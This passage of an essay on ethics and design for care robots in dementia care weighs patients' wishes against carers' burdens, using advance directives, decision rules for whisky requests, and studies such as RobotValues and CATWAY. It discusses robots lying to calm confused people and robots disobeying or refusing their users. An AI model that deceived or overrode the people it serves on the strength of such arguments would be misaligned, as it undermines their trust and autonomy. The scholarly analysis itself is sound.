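Supported decision-making rejects that approach. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets Article 12 as requiring states to abolish systems in which one person decides for another. Supporters should help the person to form and express a decision. If they cannot establish what he wants after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on his best interests. The Committee also insists on a right to take risks and make mistakes. Governments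 disagree about how to read the article, which mainly concerns decisions with legal effect, such as signing a contract, but its principle extends easily to everyday decisions, such as whether to wear a coat.

The postman says he wants to go to work, but he has no round to go to. His supporters would have to find out what he actually wants, which might be fresh air, feeling useful, or just getting out of bed. They can't learn that from his wife's tiredness. She can still refuse to walk with him at four, and he may well care that she is tired if someone tells him. Under supported decision-making, she therefore has to argue for her needs as her own, whereas under the other standards she can present them as his wishes or his good. This is an advantage when the carer is also the decision-maker. Supported decision-making gives less guidance when his own preferences conflict, as they do if he wants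 to go out but is frightened when he gets lost.

### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier values

Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and asked whether doctors should now let her die of a treatable illness.

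Dworkin thought that respect for her autonomy required it. People may smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them, so the point of autonomy can't be that each person knows best what is good for them. It must be that people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values, including how those lives end. The argument for putting the earlier decision first then goes as follows:

1. A Jehovah's Witness signs a refusal of blood transfusions, but pleads for blood when he needs it. If he is competent, doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his mind.
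2. Suppose instead that an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he demands blood in that state. If he recovered, he would be appalled to have received it. Giving it to him would violate his autonomy.
3. So a new wish cancels an earlier decision only if the person has the capacity for autonomy when expressing it.
4. A person with severe dementia has lost that capacity, so the earlier decision stands.

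Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences", because it applies even to a patient who pleads to live. Doctors might be unable to refuse such a plea, but granting it would violate the patient's autonomy.

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, the law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995) replied that carers should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018) adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people tend to overestimate how bad illness and disability will be for them. Many patients adapt to dementia, forget the values behind their directives and express new preferences. She wants families and professionals to examine how each option would affect the patient now and to reject those that would be painful or distressing.

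To answer this, Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests in having what one values come about. A sailor's critical interest in preserving his boat can survive his death, so Margo's interest in avoiding life with dementia could survive her forgetting it.

The weak point in Dworkin's argument is the move from temporary derangement to dementia. The Jehovah's Witness will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will not recover. Dworkin thought the man's expected regret only confirmed that he had never changed his mind, but it also means he could later hold the doctors to account. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting autonomy means honouring only desires that the person can be said to have now. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, likewise questions whether past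 desires still determine what is good for someone with dementia.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still have values, such as closeness to her family, even if she is too confused to act on them. As long as she can value things, her present interests should guide her care, and other people can help her act on her values.

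### A teetotaller asks for wine

Most of this debate concerns life-and-death decisions, but a robot will usually face smaller ones. For example, a woman of 84 with moderate dementia who has never drunk alcohol might see her son-in-law with a glass of wine at supper and ask the robot for one. She might ask again the next evening, and enjoy the wine.

If she avoided alcohol because she disliked the taste, even Dworkin's argument gives the robot no reason to refuse her wine now. He requires an actual past decision that anticipated the person's present circumstances, not just a lifelong habit. A religious pledge not to drink comes closer, since it expresses a conviction about how to live, but she may never have considered whether it should bind her once she had forgotten the religion. On Dresser's approach, the decision depends on how the wine affects her now. If it doesn't make her ill, interact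 with her tablets or leave her unsteady, she should have it.

Now suppose she watched her father drink himself to death and wrote, soon after her diagnosis, "If I ever ask for alcohol, don't give it to me." This meets Dworkin's requirement. Following it is also easier to justify than following Margo's directive, because she would lose very little by going without wine, while Margo would lose her life. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that a person's strong earlier interests should outweigh comparatively trivial later ones, and her interest in a glass of wine looks trivial if she is just as happy with grape juice. The robot should offer her the juice and tell her what it is. If she goes on asking for wine and each refusal upsets her, her present interest is no longer trivial, and Dresser's case for giving her the wine becomes much stronger.

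Her daughter could have an interest in either outcome. She may share her mother's old convictions and hate to see her drinking, but disapproval gives her no claim. Or she may have noticed that wine sends her mother to sleep by eight. She would then benefit from setting aside the written statement while also deciding whether to do so, so a nurse or doctor should be involved.

### An agreement the person has forgotten

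A prior agreement is an actual decision, which seems to be what Dworkin wanted, but many such agreements are about living with physical frailty. A woman who accepted a two-drink limit at 76 because of her balance may not have meant the robot to enforce it at 84, when she no longer knows why it refuses her another drink. The people drawing up the agreement should ask her directly which terms she wants to continue if she develops dementia.

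The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities regards advance planning as a form of support and says that the person should decide when a directive starts and stops applying. It describes directives as a way for people to state their preferences in case they later cannot communicate them. That description does not cover a situation in which the woman can communicate well and says she wants another drink.

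Some safeguards that suit competent users also fail when the user forgets. If a request for a higher limit has to be confirmed after an overnight delay, a woman who has forgotten making it will never confirm it. She is also unlikely to request a review, so somebody else has to notice when a term upsets her and treat her distress as an objection.

Terms that protect a carer may also be justified by the carer's reliance on them. Suppose the woman agreed to fall alerts in return for her daughter's promise to keep her at home, and the daughter gave up a job because of that agreement. The daughter's reliance is a reason to keep the alerts even after her mother has forgotten the agreement, but not to keep a term that now frightens her mother every day.

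### Robots that notice disorientation

For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (August 2026), Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed 14 people for an hour each about a robot that could recognise when someone was confused about the time or place. Four were family carers and three were professional carers. The others were nurses, mental health practitioners, an occupational therapist, and staff responsible for wellbeing and technology. No one with dementia took part, and the researchers acknowledge that people with dementia may see things differently.

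Eleven participants said that the most common confusion was about time, and eight said that nights were a particular problem. Twelve, including all the family carers, were generally open to a robot's help, as long as it supported people and didn't correct them. A professional carer suggested that the robot could say it was dark outside and not yet time to get up.

Ten participants wanted a carer involved in some situations, such as a safety risk, and six carers clearly preferred a prompt, direct alert. One family carer would rather have a phone call because it would signal urgency. But participants also insisted that the robot must reduce carers' work. Seven said that carers' tolerance for a system strongly affects whether they keep using it.

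These demands conflict because every alert at night wakes somebody. Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite an outdoor system that used GPS to detect disorientation about 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 3%. At a 3% rate, a home robot that made 40 separate judgements a night would raise about one false alarm each night. One mental health practitioner thought it would be better for everyone if the robot could get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer. That is probably true for the postman if he is content to go back to bed, but the robot should wake his wife if he reaches the front door. Someone should ask him, preferably early in his illness, what he would like the robot to do at the bedside.

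### A robot that helps in steps

Help with medicine can also suit a carer better than the person receiving it. Handing someone their tablets is quickest, but a person who only needs a reminder may lose the habit of finding them. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to give no more help than necessary. Pepper, a humanoid robot, starts with a spoken reminder, then adds gestures, and finally leads the person to the medicine, points to it and explains each step.

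Twelve healthy adults tested the robot in a university laboratory. Nine were in their twenties, and none had dementia. They first looked for an empty pill bottle by themselves, with the robot giving brief spoken hints on request, and completed the task by opening the cap. The researchers rearranged the room during a 15-minute break, and the participants then repeated the task with the robot leading the way.

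| Average result | Spoken hints only | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the bottle | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| Exchanges with the robot | 3 | 5.5 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 20.2 | 13.9 |

The participants rated the robot's usability at 83 out of 100, but some were confused by the buttons for speaking to it, and some found it slow. Their gain in speed is unsurprising, since the robot led them to the bottle, and practice may account for part of it. The test compared two fixed levels of help, so it does not show whether the robot can detect when someone needs more help. Gangaraju and colleagues treat the test as preparation for trials with older adults and people with cognitive impairment.

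If the system works for people with dementia, it could ease the conflict, because a robot can wait ten minutes while a man looks for his tablets, even when his daughter is late for work and has to leave. But it may save her less time than it seems, because the robot asks him to confirm that he has taken the medicine, and he may say yes when he hasn't. A professional carer told Wangmo and colleagues that some people need someone standing beside them, while others don't understand what the medicine is and throw it away.

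### Misleading someone to calm them

A robot could also get the postman back to bed by telling him that the sorting office had rung to give him the day off. This would probably please him, and his wife could go back to sleep. Carers already do similar things. One told Akinrintoyo and Salomons, "Sometimes we tell the truth, sometimes we don't, to reduce stress."

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes Dresser's ranking of such practices. Distraction and going along with a mistaken belief are the mildest. Outright lies are the most serious, and only protecting the person from physical or psychological harm can justify them. On this ranking, the robot should first tell the postman that it is four o'clock and dark, and offer to put the radio on. The story about the sorting office would be acceptable only if these failed and he was becoming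 distressed or about to go out alone. His wife's wish for a quiet night would not justify it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is stricter, since it lists deception among the signs of undue influence by a supporter.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave people recruited online a story about Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's. She asks her home robot when her husband will be back. He died three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. The 169 people who read this story gave the robot an average approval rating of +22.7 on a scale from −100 to +100, though opinions varied widely. Ninety-three called its behaviour deceptive, so some people evidently approved of behaviour they considered deceptive. The most common justifications were preventing harm and sparing Maria's feelings.

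The story says that ignoring Maria would not work and that telling the truth might bring back painful memories, but it never mentions distraction. The ratings therefore don't show that people would prefer the lie to a distraction such as "Tell me about Steven." The lie could also make more work for a carer if Maria refuses to go to bed until Steven arrives.

The same conflict arises over using a relative's voice. One professional carer in the Swiss interviews, whose mother had dementia, was once telephoned at work by staff while her mother raged in the background. She could not leave, and would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her voice. But an older participant said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that," and a son or daughter caring for their father did not want him to mistake the robot for them. A truthful recorded message, in which the daughter says she is at work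 and will come at six, might calm her mother just as well.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found that people with dementia often shifted between seeing a robot as alive and seeing it as a machine. One man told a robotic seal that he loved it, then pointed out where its batteries were. Believing that a robot was alive could make carers' work easier. In one case, carers got people out of bed by saying that a robot cat was waiting for them. But the belief could also cause distress, as when people thought the cat's meowing was a request that they couldn't meet.

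Wang and colleagues point out that other people usually decide whether to deceive those with dementia without consulting them. Yet someone newly diagnosed can say whether she would want a robot to tell her that her dead husband was on his way home. Her answer would be better evidence than approval ratings from strangers or the word of a relative whose own need for sleep may affect their judgment.

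## Decision rules for a robot that serves two people

An engineer can act on a family's wishes, or on a philosopher's argument, only by turning them into a rule that the robot can follow. Suppose a man of 80 with mental capacity lives with his daughter, who looks after him. At ten in the evening he asks the robot for a large whisky. If he drinks it, she will probably have to help him to the toilet during the night. The ethical positions on such conflicts suggest three rules:

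- **Weighted sum:** score each possible action for both people, multiply each score by that person's weight, add the two results and choose the action with the highest total.
- **Threshold:** obey the older person unless the risk of serious harm passes a set level.
- **Carer's cost:** obey the older person unless a carer has shown that this would cost her a substantial amount of time, money or health.

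The weighted sum gives a formula for Jenkins and Draper's weighing of interests, although they propose none themselves. The threshold rule follows Sorell and Draper's view that only serious danger justifies overriding autonomy. The carer's-cost rule builds on their remark that the burden of proof lies with carers.

### A worked example

In symbols, the weighted sum selects the action with the largest value of

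*w*U(older person) + (1 − *w*)U(carer)

where U is a person's score for the action and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 only the father counts, at *w* = 0 only the daughter counts, and at *w* = 0.5 they count equally. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns give the totals for three values of *w*.

| Action | Father | Daughter | Total | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
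|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a large whisky | 4 | −6 | 10*w* − 6 | −5 | −1 | 2 |
| Offer a small whisky | 2 | −1 | 3*w* − 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Refuse | −3 | 0 | −3*w* | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.4 |

Refusing has the same total as offering a small whisky when −3*w* = 3*w* − 1, which gives *w* = 1/6. Offering the small whisky has the same total as fetching the large one when 3*w* − 1 = 10*w* − 6, which gives *w* = 5/7. So the robot refuses if *w* is below 1/6, offers the small whisky if *w* is between 1/6 and 5/7, and fetches the large one if *w* is above 5/7. At 1/6 the daughter's score counts five times as much as her father's, and at 5/7 his counts two and a half times as much as hers.

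The robot chooses the small whisky over a wide range of *w* because it gives him half the benefit of the large one with a sixth of the burden on her. Without this option, the robot would refuse when *w* is below 6/13 and fetch the large whisky when it is above. With equal weights, the daughter would face a broken night that the small whisky would have spared her. Whoever lists the options therefore has some power over the result, even without setting *w*.

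The threshold rule ignores the daughter's score, so it protects her only when what burdens her also endangers her father. If one large whisky poses little danger to him, the robot fetches it whether her score is −6 or −60. At −60, the weighted sum would favour the large whisky only if *w* were above 59/61, or about 0.97. A designer could extend the threshold rule to serious harm to anyone, which would cover a fire near home oxygen but not a few broken nights.

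The carer's-cost rule counts the daughter's lost sleep but not her disapproval of drinking, so the result depends on what makes up her −6. Suppose the family treats a loss of 4 points or more as substantial. If all 6 points come from getting up at night, the robot should not bring the large whisky, but it may bring the small one. If 4 of the points are disapproval and only 2 are lost sleep, it should bring the large one. The weighted sum would count both unless someone removed the disapproval first. But a fixed limit makes the result change abruptly, since a loss of 3.9 points has no effect and a loss of 4 rules the drink out.

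### Comparing the two people's scores

Adding the father's 4 to the daughter's −6 makes sense only if a point means the same for both of them, and nobody has a way to check this. Suppose the daughter doubles all her scores because she likes to use bigger numbers, but neither she nor her father feels any differently about the drink. The robot now refuses when *w* is below 2/7 and fetches the large whisky only when *w* is above 5/6. If *w* is 0.75, her father gets a small whisky instead of a large one.

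One remedy is to give everyone the same total number of points. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption in part of its analysis of robots that act for several people. Here, one could raise all of a person's scores by the same amount until the lowest is zero, then divide each by their total. The father's scores become 0.58, 0.42 and 0, and the daughter's become 0, 0.45 and 0.55. With equal weights, the small whisky has the highest combined score.

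Rescaling treats a mild preference like a strong one. If the daughter minded only a tenth as much, with scores of −0.6, −0.1 and 0, her rescaled scores would be the same and her father would still get the small whisky. Without rescaling, equal weights would give him the large one, which seems right if she hardly minds.

The robot could instead choose the action whose lowest score for either person is highest, which Fickinger and colleagues call the egalitarian criterion. This also selects the small whisky, because its lowest score is −1, compared with −6 for the large whisky and −3 for refusing. The rule doesn't need *w*, but it still depends on the assumption that the daughter's −1 is a smaller loss than her father's −3.

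A family could avoid some of these problems by counting things they can observe, such as the number of nights she gets up. They would still have to decide how many disturbed nights a month to accept so that he can have his whiskies, but the trade-off would be clear to them.

### Who would set the weight

The father has a reason to set *w* at 1. His daughter has a reason to set it much lower, and so does a council that would have to pay for his care if she stopped providing it. A manufacturer may have no stake in their disagreement, but it also knows nothing about the household.

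Even a fair and well-informed person would struggle to say whether *w* should be 0.70 or 0.75, but in this example the father gets a small whisky at 0.70 and a large one at 0.75. Inferring *w* from the family's choices doesn't help much, because a family that prefers the small whisky shows only that its *w* is between 1/6 and 5/7. It would be easier to write a prior agreement about the whisky itself.

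Simulations could show people what a setting would do before they agree to it. *AI-Assisted Ethics* (2023) describes a simulated nursing home in which smart watches guide residents with dementia who get lost. The researchers scored 1,809 runs under different models of what matters. They also considered that guiding residents leaves caregivers less time for other things, such as keeping residents company. A similar simulation might estimate how often each setting would wake the daughter in a year, though the family would still have to decide how much that mattered.

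### Learning what two people want

A robot might instead learn people's scores by watching what they do. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. Both have the same goal, so the person benefits from teaching the robot accurately. Fickinger and colleagues extend this to a multi-principal assistance game, in which the robot acts for several people and tries, for example, to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they may gain by misleading the robot.

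In the whisky example with equal weights, the honest scores add up to −2 for the large whisky, 1 for the small one and −3 for refusing. If the father convinces the robot that the large whisky is worth 8 to him instead of 4, its total rises to 2 and he gets it. The daughter could instead exaggerate her scores to −10 for the large whisky and −6 for the small one. If he is honest, the robot refuses, which is what she wants. But if they both exaggerate, the totals are −2 for the large whisky, −4 for the small one and −3 for refusing, so the robot fetches the large whisky, the worst result for her.

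*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with a similar title, applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this problem. Roughly, if people may have any preferences, a decision method that never rewards them for misrepresenting those preferences must either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose. A method that involves chance can only choose at random between methods of these two kinds.

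Fickinger and colleagues also tested a common learning method on two simulated people moving around a small grid. The second person did best by behaving honestly when both valued the same feature of the grid, but did better by acting out a misleading preference when the first person valued something the second did not. A computer could work out this misleading behaviour quickly, so the difficulty of working it out offers little protection against cheating.

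One proposed solution is for the robot to learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them, so that someone who pretends to want the wrong thing has to live with it for a while. When three people vote on three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to mislead. This falls to a ninth if what voters do while the robot is learning matters as much to them as what the robot does afterwards.

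That condition is hard to meet in the father's home. He can't reach the bottle, so he can't show how much he wants a whisky by getting one himself. His daughter can show how much his drinking burdens her only by continuing to get up at night. Moving a slider in an app would require no sacrifice from either of them, so both could exaggerate.

The threshold rule largely avoids the problem of misreporting by letting one person choose. The father has no reason to misstate which drink he wants, though he might lie about how much he has already had, and his daughter might exaggerate the danger. The carer's-cost rule gives her a reason to exaggerate her burden, so she should have to support her claim with evidence, such as a record of the nights she got up.

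### Weighing arguments

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Civit, Andriella and colleagues propose weighing people's arguments instead of scores for whole outcomes. In their example, a robot assessing an older person's frailty has to decide whether to repeat a physical test when the older person and the caregiver disagree. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option or another argument. The robot can add arguments based on its own observations, such as a detected risk of falling.

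The options start with equal scores. If an option starts at 0.5 and its supporting arguments outweigh its attacking ones by E, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²). If the attacking arguments outweigh the supporting ones by E, its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²).

Suppose the caregiver's argument for repeating the test is worth 0.8, and the older person's feeling of being unsafe is worth 0.6 against it. Repeating the test scores higher, by 0.52 to 0.48. If the robot then detects a risk of falling, worth another 0.5 against repeating, not repeating scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.46.

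Unlike a single *w*, this method lets the robot tell both people which arguments determined its decision. But somebody still has to choose the starting scores, and Civit and colleagues show that these affect the result. People can also gain an advantage by adding arguments. For example, five weak reasons from a daughter, each worth 0.2, would outweigh one good reason from her father worth 0.8. If two options tie, the robot could ask both people for more information.

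### Anderson and Anderson's eldercare robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson derive a robot's principles from cases on which ethicists agree. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they use the example of a robot that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medicine.

In one case, notifying does one degree of good by preventing harm and one degree of damage to the patient's autonomy, which they write as (1, −1). Not notifying does the reverse, (−1, 1). The right action in this case is to notify, and the difference between the two actions is (2, −2). A program starts with a principle that approves every action, then tightens it until it approves all the preferred actions and none of the rejected ones. After more cases, and with a third duty to benefit the patient, the program concluded that the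 robot should notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least one degree better at preventing harm.
- Notifying is at least three degrees better at benefiting the patient.
- Notifying is at most one degree worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy.

The Andersons put a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes both simulated and physical versions. In a scenario from the earlier paper, a resident who is busy talking tells the robot he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. When he ignores a second reminder and a doctor has said he will soon be in a lot of pain, the robot tells a nurse.

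*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports a test in which five ethicists answered 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma, including medication reminders and assisted driving. They agreed with the paper's ethics program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This result is less impressive because one of the five had worked on the project and 60% of the questions came from cases that the program had learned from.

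According to the same paper, the Andersons proved that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. Their proof concerns duties, but fixed weights on people have a similar limitation. A family might think that the father's pleasure outweighs a little lost sleep, but no amount of pleasure would justify making his daughter seriously ill. No fixed *w* can express both views if his score has no upper limit.

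None of the duties in the medication principle is owed to a carer, but the program could add one. If ethicists judged two cases with identical scores differently, the program would treat this as a contradiction and look for a missing feature. For example, they might want the robot to report a refusal only when the patient's pain would keep his daughter up all night. The principle would then include her burden.

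However, the Andersons don't want machines to make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Ethicists disagree about whether a carer's lost sleep justifies limiting how much whisky a competent man drinks, so on this view the robot should leave that decision to people.

In an article for Scientific American, the Andersons imagine a robot settling a dispute between two residents who want the television remote. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. Taking turns avoids comparing how much each of them wants the remote. Turn-taking works less well in the whisky example, because the father and daughter stand to lose quite different things, but they could keep the large whisky for nights when someone else is on call.

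### Robots that ask or refuse

A robot can ask about a request before refusing it. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of senior living communities, suggests that when a resident asks for something outside their prescribed care, a robot could consult the caregiver and ask how to handle such requests in future. In the father's home, this would put the daughter in charge of his evening and give her another question to answer. The robot would do better to remind him that she is on her own tonight and ask whether a small whisky would be enough.

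*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot that reminds a resident to take medicine and lets the resident postpone the reminder. After three follow-ups, the robot's options also include recording or reporting what has happened. If its ethical software suggests more than one action, the resident's command takes priority, so the robot decides doubtful cases in the resident's favour, much as it would under the threshold rule.

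Refusing can also serve the aims of the person who gave the order. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, take the guide dog as their model for robots that sometimes disobey. Such a robot would:

1. identify the general aims that apply, including safety;
2. identify what its user wants at the moment;
3. work out how the user plans to achieve it;
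4. check whether the command fits those aims;
5. resolve any mismatch with the user.

A robot that steers its blind user away from a blocked path is helping the user get where they want to go. That example doesn't justify refusing the father his whisky for his daughter's sake, unless he has said he doesn't want to wake her.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) calculates when a robot controlled by a language model should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator first sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. In Derner's main version, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear and safe one, and 1 for asking about a clear and safe one. The penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction is 2, because someone who insists might persuade the robot to go ahead.

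Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and the robot estimates the probability *p* that it is clear. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), and asking has an expected loss of *p* + 2(1 − *p*). The robot should therefore go ahead only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the loss from carrying out an unsafe instruction were 5 instead of 20, the threshold would be 75%.

Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models. The method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Its average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods.

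This does not resolve the conflict over the whisky. The request is clear and the robot can carry it out, so it counts as unsafe only if somebody has made a rule against it or said that the father may not give such orders. If the family did ban whisky, the robot would treat fetching one as an error as serious as following an instruction that could injure someone. Derner acknowledges that the costs "state a preference rather than an estimate", so, as with *w*, it matters whose preference they state.

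### RobotValues

Some household robots plan their actions with vision-language models, which process both images and text. A family might then set priorities in words, for instance by telling the robot to put the father's privacy first. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces RobotValues, a test of how these models choose between competing values and whether they follow such instructions.

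The researchers used AI models to generate 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a list of possible actions, for a total of 59,612 actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot could clean the floor or comfort her. Language models also described how the people affected might react to each action. The researchers then used those reactions to label the value that each action put first.

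Left to choose for themselves, the ten models tended to favour safety and accommodation, meaning that they fitted in with what people were doing. They were much less likely to choose actions that protected privacy. The researchers then told them which value to put first:

| Instruction | Correct choices, lowest to highest model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the model's default | 65–80% | about 35% |
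| Conflicted with the default | 13–25% | about 20% |

The models chose wrongly in about 80% of the conflicting cases, which is no better than chance. This was partly because they did not recognise which value an action served, but even when they recognised it, they chose correctly only 16–29% of the time. Training one small model on the scenes raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%.

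A family should therefore not assume that the robot will follow a written priority. If it reverts to its defaults, the father's privacy is more likely to suffer than his safety. Important limits should be built into ordinary software that the model cannot override. For instance, the software might let the robot message the daughter only after a fall. The family should also test each setting with a few requests. Additional training might help, but even the trained model got more than one in five conflicting cases wrong.

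Han and colleagues did not use RobotValues to test whether a model can put one person ahead of another, for example by favouring a father over his daughter or giving his interests two and a half times the weight of hers. The value "command", which means following the owner's commands, is close to desire-based assistance, and "loyalty", which means maximising the owner's interests, is close to interest-based assistance. But both refer to a single owner, and together they account for only 6% of the actions.

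Most of the models were also small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), so larger ones might follow instructions better. Each model chose from a written list after seeing a single artificial picture, whereas a robot in the father's home would have to keep to the family's settings night after night, including when he asks for the whisky again.
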